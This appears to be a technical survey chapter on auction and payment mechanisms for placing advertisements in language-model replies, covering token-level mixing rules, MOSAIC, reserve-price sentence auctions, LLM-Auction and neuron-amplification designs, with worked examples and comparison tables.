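The linear rule is equivalent to training a single model on the parties' data, pooled in proportion to their bids. The log-linear rule is equivalent to training a single model by reinforcement learning on the bid-weighted average of their reward functions, with a KL penalty. The log-linear rule therefore has the same form as the exact solution to the shared objective, with bids as weights.

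However, Dütting and colleagues show that the log-linear rule is not monotone. Their example has two parties and three tokens, with $p_1=(0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.1)$ and $p_2=(0.5,\ 0.1,\ 0.4)$, and the second party bids 1.

| Party 1's bid | Linear rule | Log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.100, 0.400) | (0.500, 0.100, 0.400) |
| 1 | (0.500, 0.250, 0.250) | (0.556, 0.222, 0.222) |
| Very large | (0.500, 0.400, 0.100) | (0.500, 0.400, 0.100) |

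Both parties want the first token to have a probability of 0.5, but with equal bids the log-linear rule gives it 0.556. Multiplying the parties' probabilities lowers the combined probability of the tokens they disagree about, which raises the first token's probability. When party 1 raises its bid from 0 to 1, the second and third tokens move towards its ideal but the first moves away. The partial order doesn't rank the two outcomes, so no payment rule can satisfy payment monotonicity here.

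This failure depends on what one assumes about the parties' preferences. If party 1 cared only about the KL divergence of the result from its own distribution, raising its bid from 0 to 1 would help it, because the divergence falls from 0.416 to 0.105. Dütting and colleagues consider the log-linear rule reasonable for parties with such preferences. A designer who doesn't know how parties weigh one token's probability against another's has more reason to use the linear rule.

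### Paying the critical bid

In a second-price auction for a single item, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Dütting and colleagues extend this payment rule to tokens using a procedure they call stable sampling.

With the other parties' bids fixed, a token is undersampled for a party if its probability when that party bids zero is no higher than the party wants, and oversampled otherwise. As the party raises its bid, a monotone rule moves probability from oversampled tokens to undersampled ones.

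The platform draws a random number $r$ before seeing the party's bid. In stable sampling, each value of $r$ has one oversampled token, one undersampled token and a threshold. A bid below the threshold produces the oversampled token, and a bid at or above it produces the undersampled one. Dütting and colleagues prove that every monotone rule can be sampled this way under the partial order above. The party pays the threshold if its bid changed the token, and nothing otherwise.

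For example, suppose $p_1=(0.8,\ 0.2)$ and $p_2=(0.2,\ 0.8)$, both parties bid 1, and the platform uses the linear rule. If party 1 bids $b$, the first token's probability is

$$q_1(b)=\frac{0.8\,b+0.2}{b+1}=0.8-\frac{0.6}{b+1}.$$

A bid of 1 therefore raises it from 0.2 to 0.5. The platform draws $r$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and produces the first token if $r$ is at most $q_1(b)$.

| Random draw $r$ | Token if party 1 bids 0 | Token if party 1 bids 1 | Party 1 pays |
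|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First | First | 0 |
| 0.3 | Second | First | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Second | First | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Second | Second | 0 |

When $r$ is 0.4, for instance, a bid of 0.5 would have been just enough to produce the first token. When $r$ is 0.7, party 1 would have had to bid 5. Averaging the charge over all values of $r$ gives

$$z_1=\int_0^1\bigl[q_1(1)-q_1(b)\bigr]\,db=0.5-0.8+0.6\ln 2\approx 0.116.$$

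With more than two tokens, the same formula applies to the total probability of the undersampled tokens. The expected charge is the same for any stable sampling method the platform uses.

Dütting and colleagues also express the charge through the distance between $q$ and the party's ideal distribution, but their formula subtracts the two distances in the wrong order. It would give −0.116 here, meaning that the platform pays the party. The Gemini note in Woodruff and colleagues corrects the sign:

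$$z_i(b_i)=\tfrac12\int_0^{b_i}\bigl(\|q(b)-p_i\|_1-\|q(b_i)-p_i\|_1\bigr)\,db,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all tokens.

To see how this payment affects incentives, suppose that party 1's benefit in dollars equals the first token's probability, up to its ideal of 0.8. If it bids 0.5, it pays an average of 0.043 and its net benefit is 0.357. If it bids 1, its net benefit is 0.384, and if it bids 2, the payment rises to 0.259 and its net benefit falls to 0.341. Bidding 1 is best because the price per unit of each increase in probability is the bid at which that increase becomes available, so a party that bids its true value buys only the increases worth their price. This argument requires the party's benefit to rise in proportion to the probability. The partial order alone doesn't imply that, so Dütting and colleagues don't prove that the auction is strategyproof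 in general.

Stable sampling lets a platform show an advertiser which token its money bought and which one would have appeared otherwise. The platform can't always do this for every advertiser on the same random draw. Dütting and colleagues construct two-party examples in which no single sampling procedure is stable for both parties. Even then, the platform can charge each party the right amount on average.

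### The demonstration

Dütting and colleagues tried both mixing rules on a custom version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which gave them access to the token probabilities. Both parties used the same model with different prompts, one asking for a one-sentence ad for a flight with the fictitious Alpha Airlines and the other for a stay at the fictitious Beta Resort. The researchers then varied Alpha's share of the total bids.

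The text mentioned both companies when Alpha's share was between 0.4 and 0.75 under the linear rule, but only at 0.45 and 0.5 under the log-linear rule. Above these ranges the text advertised only Alpha, and below them only Beta. A small change in the bids therefore has a much larger effect under the log-linear rule.

The results were worse when the two parties were competitors, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel. Neither rule produced a joint ad. With equal bids, the linear rule produced an ad for a "Gamma Resort", and when Gamma's share was 0.45 it produced one for a "Beta Hotel". Neither of these was one of the two competitors. At a share of 0.4 it went back to producing an ad for Gamma Hotel, although Gamma was bidding less than Beta.

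Such mix-ups happen because the linear rule in effect chooses anew which model writes each token. Suppose, to simplify, that one model would write "Gamma Hotel" and the other "Beta Resort", and that each would add its own second word whatever the first word was. With equal bids, half of all texts would then name a place that doesn't exist. Dütting and colleagues expect further training for the task to solve the problem.

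The model also made up special offers. One joint ad promised "a week-long stay at the Beta resort for just $1000", though neither prompt mentioned a price. A real company would want to check such a sentence before paying for it, but it can't if it buys the sentence one token at a time.

The demonstration includes one text for each setting and no payments. It shows that mixing token probabilities can produce readable ads, but not how advertisers would bid or whether users would respond.

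### Objections to selling single tokens

Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken, who designed the MOSAIC auction for whole replies, raise three objections in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*.

The first is what auction theorists call the exposure problem, in which a bidder may pay for part of a package and fail to get the rest. For example, a later "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence that an advertiser has already paid for. In another of their examples, an airline pays for every token of a sentence that tells readers where to find the cheapest flights to Hawaii, but loses the token that would have been its name, so it has paid to introduce a competitor's ad.

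Second, a party can gain by submitting a false model. In the example above, party 1 could submit a model with probabilities of (1, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.2) and still bid 1. The first token's probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and party 1's expected charge from 0.116 to 0.155. Its net benefit would rise from 0.384 to 0.445, which is more than it could get with its true model at any bid. Party 1 wouldn't need a deep understanding of language models to do this, since it would only be exaggerating a preference it already has. It is therefore safe to assume that parties can't usefully falsify their models only if the platform builds the models itself or can inspect how the parties built theirs.

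The third objection is that advertisers pay more for longer replies. If every token were contested as in the example, a 100-token reply would cost party 1 about 11.6 and a 200-token reply twice as much, though a longer ad may be worth no more. In practice the increase would be smaller, because advertisers pay nothing for a token on which all the models agree.

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) points out that bidding over token probabilities blurs the line between the answer and the advertising, because the whole reply may come from a distribution biased towards advertisers. Users may therefore have no separate ad to skip, as they would if the ad appeared in a box.

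Dütting and colleagues anticipated the complaint that advertisers care about finished texts, not single words. They defend a stateless design, in which the auction for each token depends only on the text so far, by pointing out that language models work the same way. In their view, the next-token probabilities of a party's model already summarise that party's preferences over longer texts. Asking a party for its full preferences would require it to value every possible distribution, which is harder than the problem language models are trained to solve. The stateless design also needs few extra runs of the models.

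They added that existing models neither reason about whole texts nor plan ahead. That claim was about the models of 2023 and has become less convincing, because the version of Gemini that Woodruff and colleagues used explores several possible solutions before answering. The exposure problem doesn't depend on planning anyway. The airline's model may assign its probabilities as if the sentence will end with the airline's name, but another party's model can supply the ending.

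### An auction that remembers

One way to answer these objections is to let the auction keep a record as the text grows. *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the case where a single advertiser wins a place in the reply, such as a link on its name. Each advertiser reports continuation values instead of a bid. A continuation value, $V_i(s)$, measures how good the text so far, $s$, is for advertiser $i$, accounting for how the text might continue and the penalty for straying from the reference model.

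The platform also tracks the probability that each advertiser will win. To write a token, it picks an advertiser according to these probabilities and draws from the distribution that the advertiser's reported values imply. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so an advertiser's probability of winning rises if its distribution made the chosen token likely.

Each advertiser pays an entry fee at the start. At every token, the platform multiplies the advertiser's probability of winning by its continuation value, then charges the advertiser for any increase in this product or refunds any decrease.

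In the airline's problem with $\lambda=1$ and two airlines, suppose the next token will be one of their names and the reference model gives each name a probability of 50%. Each airline values the reply at 1 if it contains its own name and at 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each has a 50% chance of winning. Each has a continuation value of $\ln\bigl(\tfrac12e^1+\tfrac12e^0\bigr)\approx0.62$, so the product of the two is 0.31. If the first airline's name appears, its chance of winning rises to 73%, its continuation value to 1 and the product to 0.73, so it pays another 0.42. If the other name appears, the product drops to zero and the first airline gets back 0.31.

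When an advertiser reports truthfully, these charges and refunds exactly offset changes in the reply's value to the advertiser. Its net benefit is therefore the same whichever reply appears, which removes the exposure problem. The total charge also doesn't build up with every extra token, because it depends only on the values at the start and the end.

The platform also has to stop advertisers from changing their story halfway through. It requires the values reported for the possible next tokens to agree with the value already on record for the current text:

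$$V_i(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_i(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $(s,a)$ is the text after adding token $a$. An airline with 0.62 on record may report 1 and 0 for the two names, but not 1 and 1. With this restriction, Liu and colleagues prove that truthful reports are best for an advertiser at every point in the text, whatever the others report. They also prove that the result falls short of the best possible welfare by at most $\lambda\log n$ with $n$ advertisers.

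The formulas imply that, with the Bayesian updates, the separate draws for each token give finished replies the same probabilities as a much simpler procedure, in which the platform picks one advertiser at the start and lets its model write everything. This prevents a "Gamma Resort", but it also rules out the joint ad for the airline and the resort, which was the original reason for mixing models.

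Few advertisers could calculate continuation values, so Liu and colleagues have the platform estimate them from advertising data and report them on the advertisers' behalf. The proof assumes that these estimates are exact. Advertisers would also have to trust the platform to report how much they are willing to pay, even though it collects their payments. In the version meant for use, only the final winner pays. The platform can sometimes owe the winner money instead, but it doesn't lose money on average.

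Liu and colleagues tested the auction in simulation with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on queries about workouts, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each topic. A second model predicted how much each reply was worth to the advertisers. The token-level auction earned an average revenue of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for MOSAIC and 0.75 for a simpler method in which each advertiser submits a complete reply to a second-price auction. Welfare was 0.52 for the token-level auction, 0.44 for MOSAIC and 0.51 for the second-price auction. The similar welfare of the token-level and second-price auctions fits the equivalence above, since in both one advertiser in effect writes the whole reply.

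The new auction scored 66.5 for response quality and MOSAIC scored 60.4. This score rates how natural, accurate and unobtrusive the ads are as well as how good the answer is, and the reference model's replies scored only about 53. A high score therefore doesn't show that users would prefer a reply with ads to one without.

### Mixing tokens without bids

Models can also be combined token by token without a market or payments. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, do this to write a statement that people with different opinions can accept, giving everyone equal weight. Each person writes down an opinion, and a language model prompted with that opinion stands in for them. Another model proposes a few likely next tokens at each point, which produces a branching tree of possible statements. A person's benefit from a statement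 depends on how likely their stand-in is to write it.

The first method chooses a lottery over complete statements to maximize Nash welfare, the product of the people's expected benefits. Suppose the stand-ins for two people would write only statement A, and the stand-in for a third would write only statement B. If A has probability $p$, the product is $p\cdot p\cdot(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is two thirds. Maximizing the total benefit instead would produce A every time.

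The lottery is in what economists call the core, meaning that no group can do better by leaving with its proportional share of the probability. For the third person in the example, that share is one third. To turn the lottery into a rule for writing, Blair and Larson choose each next token with a probability equal to the share of the remaining probability held by statements that continue with that token. The fairness comes from planning over whole statements, and the stateless token auction avoids such planning.

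Planning on this scale takes a lot of computation, because even with only two options per token, there are about $10^{15}$ possible 50-token statements. Blair and Larson reduce the number by choosing several tokens at a time, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. They prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large if the reduction removes statements that everyone would have liked.

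The second method looks for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person. It uses beam search, which extends several partial statements at once and keeps the best four at each step. Blair and Larson scored each finished statement by its highest level of surprise across the stand-ins, so lower scores are better. On three issues, beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts and 9.67 for a version of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts whole statements and has participants criticise and vote on them.

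Beam search had an advantage in this comparison because it chose tokens using the same kind of score used to judge the results. That score may not reflect what people think. In data from 42 people who each rated five statements about abortion, the stand-ins' scores agreed only loosely with the ratings, though the agreement improved when the model saw more of what each person had written.

The second method gives the least satisfied person the most influence, so someone could gain by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for further discussion rather than as binding decisions, which would also give people less reason to exaggerate.

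## Auctioning influence over whole replies

MOSAIC, the auction of Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, avoids the token auction's exposure problem by selling influence over finished texts. The platform writes several candidate replies first, and the advertisers' scores then change each candidate's chance of reaching the user:

1. A user asks a question, and the platform generates $M$ candidate replies $y_1,\dots,y_M$.
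2. Each advertiser's reward model scores every candidate.
3. The platform gives each candidate the probability
$$q_j=\frac{a_j\exp\left(\sum_i r_i(y_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k a_k\exp\left(\sum_i r_i(y_k)/\tau\right)},\qquad a_j=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_j)}.$$
4. It draws one reply with these probabilities and shows it to the user.
5. It charges each advertiser for how far its scores moved the probabilities.

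Here $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that wrote the candidates, and $\tau$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the shared objective. If the reference model wrote the candidates, every $a_j$ is 1. The formula is the exact solution to the shared objective, restricted to $M$ replies. As $M$ grows, the output approaches that of a perfectly tuned model, without any fine-tuning.

An advertiser that has no reward model can submit a language model instead. The platform scores a reply by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the advertiser's model to its probability under the reference model.

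A small set of candidates may contain nothing an advertiser wants. Suppose that one in a hundred of the reference model's replies about Hawaii names a certain airline, that the airline scores those replies 2 and all others 0, and that $\tau$ is 1. The perfectly tuned model would name the airline 6.9% of the time. If the platform draws 20 candidates from the reference model, there is an 82% chance that none names the airline, and the user sees the name only 5.4% of the time on average.

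The platform can improve on this by describing the advertisers in the prompt, so that more candidates mention them. The factor $a_j$ prevents the description from giving them free advertising. If half the candidates now name the airline, $a_j$ averages about 0.02 for those and 2 for the rest, which cancels the prompt's effect and leaves only the effect of the airline's scores.

### What an advertiser pays

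The smallest case has two equally likely replies, $\tau=1$ and a single advertiser that scores the replies 2 and 0. The first reply appears with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx0.881$, so the advertiser's expected reward is 1.762. The advertiser pays 0.328, which is $\tau$ times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original 50–50. This payment has the same form as the externality payment in fine-tuning. The table compares reporting the true scores with two false reports.

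| Report | Probability of the first reply | True expected reward | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 1.462 | 0.111 | 1.351 |
| (2, 0), the truth | 88.1% | 1.762 | 0.328 | 1.434 |
| (4, 0) | 98.2% | 1.964 | 0.603 | 1.361 |

Twenty candidates don't represent every reply a model might write very well, but MOSAIC avoids the problem that Nisan and Ronen found with approximate VCG methods, because all of the approximation happens in step 1, before anyone's scores count. For any fixed set of candidates, the probabilities in step 3 are exactly optimal, which makes MOSAIC another "maximal in range" method. An advertiser therefore does best by scoring the candidates honestly, however many there are, though with only one candidate the scores have no effect and nobody pays.

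The candidate replies, like a menu of models in fine-tuning, must not depend on the reports. If advertisers write the descriptions that go into the prompt, a misleading description is a kind of report that the proof of truthfulness doesn't cover.

### The payment offset

With several advertisers, write $R(y)$ for the sum of everyone's scores for a reply and $R_{-i}(y)$ for the sum without advertiser $i$. The charge is

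$$p_i=\sum_j q_j\,r_i(y_j)\;-\;\tau\ln\sum_j a_j e^{R(y_j)/\tau}\;+\;\tau\ln\sum_j a_j e^{R_{-i}(y_j)/\tau}.$$

The last term is the payment offset. It doesn't contain advertiser $i$'s own scores, so advertiser $i$ would still do best by reporting truthfully without it. But an honest advertiser's net benefit would then equal the middle term, which is the same for every advertiser regardless of contribution.

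If a second advertiser with scores of (0, 1) joins the example, the first reply's probability falls to 73.1%. Without the offset, the platform would have to pay both advertisers, leaving each with a net benefit of 2.313. With the offset, the first advertiser pays 0.462 and has a net benefit of 1.000, while the second pays 0.083 and has a net benefit of 0.186. Each of these net benefits equals the amount by which that advertiser's presence raises the shared objective.

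This alignment matters to a platform that wants its most valuable advertisers to return. In experiments by Soumalias and colleagues, the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its net benefit was 0.8 with the offset and 0.4 without it.

### Why an honest advertiser can end up below zero

Full individual rationality is impossible here. Suppose an advertiser dislikes both replies, perhaps because each recommends a competitor, and scores them −1 and −3. The gap between the scores is still 2, so with no one else in the auction the first reply again appears with probability 0.881. A strategyproof rule must charge this advertiser the same as the advertiser with scores of (2, 0). If the charges differed, the advertiser charged more would submit the other's scores and get the same reply probabilities for less. With a charge of 0.328, the advertiser who dislikes both replies has an expected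 payoff of −1.566.

The platform could pay 1.566 to anyone who sends a report like this, but an advertiser with scores of −11 and −13 would still end up ten points below zero. Scores that come from log probabilities have no lower limit, so no fixed payment is enough for every advertiser. Sun and colleagues didn't have this problem in fine-tuning because they required non-negative scores.

MOSAIC does give an honest advertiser a weaker protection. The advertiser does at least as well as it would have by staying out, provided the platform would have drawn from the same candidates. The unhappy advertiser would have averaged −2 by staying out. This comparison does not apply when the prompt describes the advertisers, because leaving the auction would then also change the candidates.

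Many later designs restore individual rationality by measuring an advertiser's benefit only in clicks. A click never has negative value, so an advertiser that gets no clicks and pays nothing breaks even. However, this simplification leaves out the harm to an airline when a reply praises its rival.

### Tests and running costs

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2 7B on 50 user queries, repeating each with 25 random seeds. With 20 candidate replies, the output was close to optimal, but only when the prompt described the advertisers. The researchers had to estimate the optimum because no one can list every possible reply. The test supports using a small set of candidates when the prompt includes these descriptions, but gives less reason to expect good results from candidates generated without them.

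The main practical drawback is the computation spent generating replies that no one will read. Engineers measure this computation in forward passes, each a single run of a model over a text. Generating a reply of $L$ tokens takes $L$ passes, while scoring a finished reply takes one. With $n$ advertisers and $M$ candidate replies, MOSAIC therefore needs $M(L+n+1)$ passes, including one per candidate to compute its probability under the reference model. A token auction runs all $n$ models for each token, so it needs $L\cdot n$ passes.

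With 20 candidates of 100 tokens each, MOSAIC requires 2,120 passes for five advertisers and 3,020 for fifty. A token auction requires 500 and 5,000 respectively. MOSAIC needs fewer passes once there are at least 26 advertisers, because each extra advertiser adds one pass per candidate instead of one per token. In the tests, generating one reply took 12.0 seconds and generating 20 took 60.5. The time grew much more slowly than the number of replies, but a minute is far too long for someone waiting for an answer. Faster hardware shortens both times but doesn't remove the work of generating the extra replies.

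*LLMAdBench* describes the same trade-off more generally. Auctions over tokens or replies can take the whole context into account but often need repeated runs of the model. Auctions that choose ads before the model starts writing are more efficient but may rely on coarse measures of relevance. Most designs since MOSAIC try to improve this trade-off by changing what the platform sells.

### Places in a summary or among retrieved passages

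Avinava Dubey and colleagues proposed one of the earliest alternatives in 2024. Their auction sells prominence in a language model's summary of several ads. In the same year, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi and colleagues adapted retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. They used ads as the documents. For each segment of the reply, such as a sentence, an auction picks an ad based on its bid and relevance, and the model writes the segment around it. This needs no extra drafts. However, Han and Dai point out in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* that every segment has to carry an ad, and that the version that puts several ads in one segment has no proof of truthfulness.

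*LERA* (2026) runs a similar auction in two stages and charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Its proof shows that honest bidding is best on average over the model's random choice of wording. The proof assumes that once an ad appears, its wording can change the chance of a click but not the value of a click. The paper acknowledges that pushy or misleading phrasing could break this assumption by attracting clicks from people who then buy nothing.

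Competing ads also take readers from one another. On a search page, a higher bid never moves an ad down. In a chatbot's answer, the order may follow the argument of the text, and *Truthful by Omission* (2026) shows that a higher bid can then cost an advertiser clicks. Here is an invented example about running shoes, where the platform places two ads so as to maximize the sum of bids times click rates, without allowing for readers who stop early:

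| Brand | Click rate in the opening passage | Click rate in the later passage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% |
| B | 5% | 10% |

If the bids are equal, brand A gets the opening and 10% of readers click on it. If A bids more than 2.5 times as much as B, B gets the opening and A moves to the later passage, where its click rate is higher, at 12% of the readers who get that far. But if 30% of readers stop after the first ad, only 8.4% of all readers click on A, although it bid more. A truthful auction has to prevent this, since no price can make an advertiser report a high value when doing so gets it fewer clicks.

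The remedy, called click thinning, leaves out some of the ads the matching selected, so that a higher bid never lowers the expected number of clicks. The resulting auction is truthful in expectation and achieves at least half the best possible welfare even in the worst case, though welfare for a typical answer may be higher.

Advertisers' values may also rise and fall together. A user who asks where to buy shoes today is worth more to every shoe company than one who asks how shoes are made. *Beyond Independent Values* (2026) uses this correlation to set prices. A bidder's price may depend on what the other bids suggest about the user, but its own bid affects what it pays only by determining whether it wins. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won and losers pay nothing, so honest bidding is best and no honest bidder loses money. Among auctions with these properties that never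 pay the bidders, this auction earns the most revenue, provided the platform has learned the true distribution of advertisers' values.

### Sentences with a reserve price

In May 2026 Han and Dai let ordinary, ad-free content compete for each segment. They give this content, which they call organic, a relevance $q_0$ and a value $\hat f(q_0)$ that the platform chooses. An ad with relevance $q_i$ can enter the auction only if its bid per click reaches the reserve price

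$$r_i=\frac{\hat f(q_0)}{q_i}.$$

Advertisers have to bid more when their ads are less relevant. The reserve price here is the bid above which an ad adds more to total welfare than the organic content it might displace, whereas most auctions set a reserve price to raise revenue.

One of their tests asks what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. The organic content has a relevance of 0.80, and $\hat f(q_0)=2q_0^{0.8}\approx1.67$. Applying the formula to the five ads in the test gives these reserves:

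| Ad | Relevance | Bid | Reserve price | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Yes |
| SunWing Airlines | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Yes |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | No |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | No |

The platform then draws one source for the sentence. Each source's probability starts from its relevance, and an ad's probability rises exponentially with its bid times its relevance, as in the shared objective. For the first sentence, the probabilities are about 35% for organic content, 35% for TropicStay and 30% for SunWing. If SunWing wins and the user clicks, SunWing pays about 2.71, a little above its reserve.

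Han and Dai prove that both this auction and a version that picks the best set of ads for the whole reply are strategyproof and individually rational. They assume that click rates are proportional to relevance and, in the sentence-by-sentence version, treat each sentence as a separate auction. Their proof therefore doesn't rule out that an advertiser that can appear only once might prefer to lose the first sentence and win a cheaper one later.

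They compared their auctions with those of Hajiaghayi and colleagues on three-sentence replies, running 100 trials for each of four scenarios. The version that allows the same ad to win repeatedly earned 1.64 per ad in the Hawaii test, compared with 1.13 for its older counterpart, and raised welfare from 5.00 to 5.90. The older auction always inserted three ads, and one of its sample replies switched from describing the islands' beauty to recommending NovaSkin's skincare.

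Revenue per ad makes an auction that shows fewer ads look more profitable than it is. Multiplying it by the average number of ads gives revenue per reply, which is roughly 3.5 for the new auction and 3.4 for the old one. For the versions that choose all the ads at once, it is about 2.1 for the new auction and 2.6 for the old one. So the reserve price improved the replies by keeping them closer to the ad-free answer, but it sometimes reduced the platform's revenue. A platform that needs more revenue could admit more ads by choosing a lower $\hat f$, and the auction would still be strategyproof.

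### A response distribution that the model learns

*LLM-Auction*, by Chujie Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba, has no separate step for choosing ads. It puts the candidate ads and bids into the model's prompt and trains the model to write the reply that the auction should produce. Training alternates between two steps. The first uses the current model's replies, and the clicks on them, to improve a click predictor. In the second, the model writes several replies to each query and learns to prefer the one with the highest score. A reply's score is the sum of each ad's bid times its predicted clicks, minus penalties for too many ads or bad formatting. When a user asks a question, the trained model writes only one reply.

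The ideal version of this model has the same exponential form as MOSAIC, and a truthful charge exists for it. But the platform can't compute that charge exactly, because it involves sums like those in MOSAIC's payment formula over every possible reply instead of 20. The platform therefore uses a first-price rule, under which each advertiser pays its own bid for each click.

This rule gives ordinary advertisers a strong reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. Consider the single advertiser from the MOSAIC example again, and suppose that it values a click at 2, that users always click if the first reply appears and never click otherwise, and that the strength of the pull towards the reference model, $\beta$, is 1. Zhao and colleagues derive the best bid for such an advertiser:

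$$b=v-\beta\,\frac{A}{V},$$

where $v$ is the value of a click, $A$ the expected number of clicks and $V$ the variance of clicks across replies. At a bid of zero, $A$ is 0.5 and $V$ is 0.25, so the formula gives $2-2=0$. The advertiser does best by bidding nothing and taking the clicks it gets for free. If a click were worth 4, it would bid only about 0.79. Competition would push these bids up, but not to the truth.

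The first-price rule is truthful for another kind of advertiser, one that tries to get as much value as it can while earning a required return on every dollar spent. If a click is worth \$6 and the company requires \$3 for each dollar, it can pay up to \$2 per click. The rule charges exactly the bid, and a higher bid never brings fewer clicks, so the company should bid \$2 whatever others do. This argument assumes the ideal model, which a trained model only approximates, though in the tests higher bids consistently brought more clicks after three rounds of training.

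Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 12,000 queries and tested it on 3,000 others, with 100 real ads from an e-commerce platform. Another language model simulated the users and their clicks.

| Method | Revenue per query | Share of ads clicked | Ads per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.37 | 44% | 4.42 |
| Retrieval auction of Hajiaghayi and colleagues | 82.15 | 44% | 2.98 |
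| MOSAIC | 106.56 | 55% | 3.33 |
| *LLM-Auction* | 170.86 | 76% | 2.44 |

The trained model found ads that suited the query and came from high bidders, and it used fewer of them. Most of this gain came from giving the click predictor the whole reply as input. Removing the reply's text from that input reduced revenue to 76.45.

The researchers calculated revenue as bids times clicks, using randomly drawn bids that they kept the same for every method. In practice, advertisers who pay what they bid would bid less, while those in MOSAIC have no reason to. The 60% revenue advantage over MOSAIC is therefore good evidence that the trained model matches ads to queries better, but not that a platform would collect 60% more. Real users also click far fewer than three quarters of the ads they see.

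### Drafts, strength levels and neurons

Other designs let advertisers bid on how strongly a reply promotes them. In *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026), a bid of $k$ buys $k$ drafts of the reply. More drafts raise the chance of getting one that users will want to click, but each extra draft helps less. If drafts' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single draft would average 0.5, the best of three 0.75 and the best of nine 0.9. Because expected engagement rises with the bid, the platform can set charges that make the auction truthful in expectation and individually rational. The paper's demonstration used 30 drafts for one advertiser and one query. An evaluator scored them on a five-point scale that ranks drafts but doesn't predict click rates, so the demonstration doesn't show what a platform would earn.

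*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does the heavy computation outside the conversation. The example is a chatbot that recommends restaurants in a food court. Each restaurant has a strength level from 0, which leaves it out, to 4, which makes the chatbot sound like a pushy salesman. The platform searches for the combination of levels with the highest total value to restaurants and users, then keeps it fixed for an hour or a day. Language models trained on each party's data estimate the values, so the platform doesn't have to wait for bids on each reply.

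Testing a combination requires generating many replies, so the search reduces computation by judging some replies from their first 30, 60 or 120 tokens before generating all 240. Calculating VCG payments then requires another search for each restaurant, with that restaurant left out. Reusing the statistical model from the main search cut the computation for these payments by more than 99%.

All the guarantees hold up to an error $\varepsilon$, the most by which the chosen combination can fall short of the best. A restaurant can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by lying, and an honest one can lose at most $\varepsilon$ by taking part. In practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because measuring it requires knowing the best combination. Reusing the main search also lets a restaurant's report influence its own benchmark, as happened with saved checkpoints in fine-tuning, though the measured error in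 the benchmark was close to zero.

The simulation had two restaurants, five types of user and 25 combinations. With budgets of at least 32,000 tokens, the best method reached an average welfare of 190.7, compared with 185.9 for spreading the budget evenly over full-length replies. This improvement of under 3% is less useful than the saving in payment costs.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to promote brands by amplifying individual neurons inside the model. A neuron is a small unit that computes one number as the model processes text, and some neurons make a particular brand's name more likely. The researchers find these by giving the model fill-in-the-blank sentences about a brand and measuring how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the brand's name. They then subtract the neuron's contribution to competing brands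 and rank the neurons by the result. To promote a brand, the platform doubles the output of the brand's top $k$ neurons while the model writes, then rescales the layer so that its overall activity stays the same.

The platform offers each advertiser a menu of values of $k$ with a price for each. The prices depend only on the other advertisers' bids, so an advertiser can't lower them by lying. The platform then gives each advertiser the option that is best for it given its stated value. The menu always includes zero neurons for free, which makes the auction individually rational. A neural network sets the other prices to maximize revenue plus a weighted score for the quality of the reply.

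In one example, a user who has seen news of a humanitarian crisis asks where to donate. The Red Cross gets a brief mention for free. For 0.372, the platform amplifies 200 neurons and the reply includes more detail and a link to the charity's website. For 0.419, it amplifies 700 and the charity appears much nearer the top. (Advertisers' values for the full click score run from 0 to 1.)

The tests covered 100 pairs of brands on three small open models and 20 groups of three brands on one of those models. Amplifying more of a brand's neurons made the model mention it more, and amplifying a competitor's neurons had a smaller effect. The effect was weak with a multiplier of 1.5 or less, while at 3 the model often did little but repeat brand names. Giving more weight to users raised the quality score and lowered revenue, as intended, but a language model supplied the scores for both quality and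 clicks.

The truthfulness of this auction depends on the brands not interfering with each other. An advertiser's bid can't change its own menu, but it does affect its rivals' prices. If a rival's amplified neurons reduce the advertiser's clicks, the advertiser could gain by bidding falsely to raise the rival's prices. Yun and colleagues found that this interference was small but not zero, and they didn't search for profitable false bids of this kind.

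The table compares the designs with the fullest published tests. "Text access" means that the operator only needs to send prompts and receive replies.

| Design | What parties report | Access to the model | What the designers guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | Scores for every candidate reply, or a language model that implies them | Replies and their probabilities, but not the model's weights | Truth is best for any fixed candidates; no full individual rationality |
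| Han and Dai | A bid per click | Text access, plus relevance scores for ads and organic content | Strategyproof and individually rational if clicks are proportional to relevance |
| *LLM-Auction* | A bid per click | Permission to fine-tune the model | Truthful for advertisers with a required return, under the ideal model; others bid below their value |
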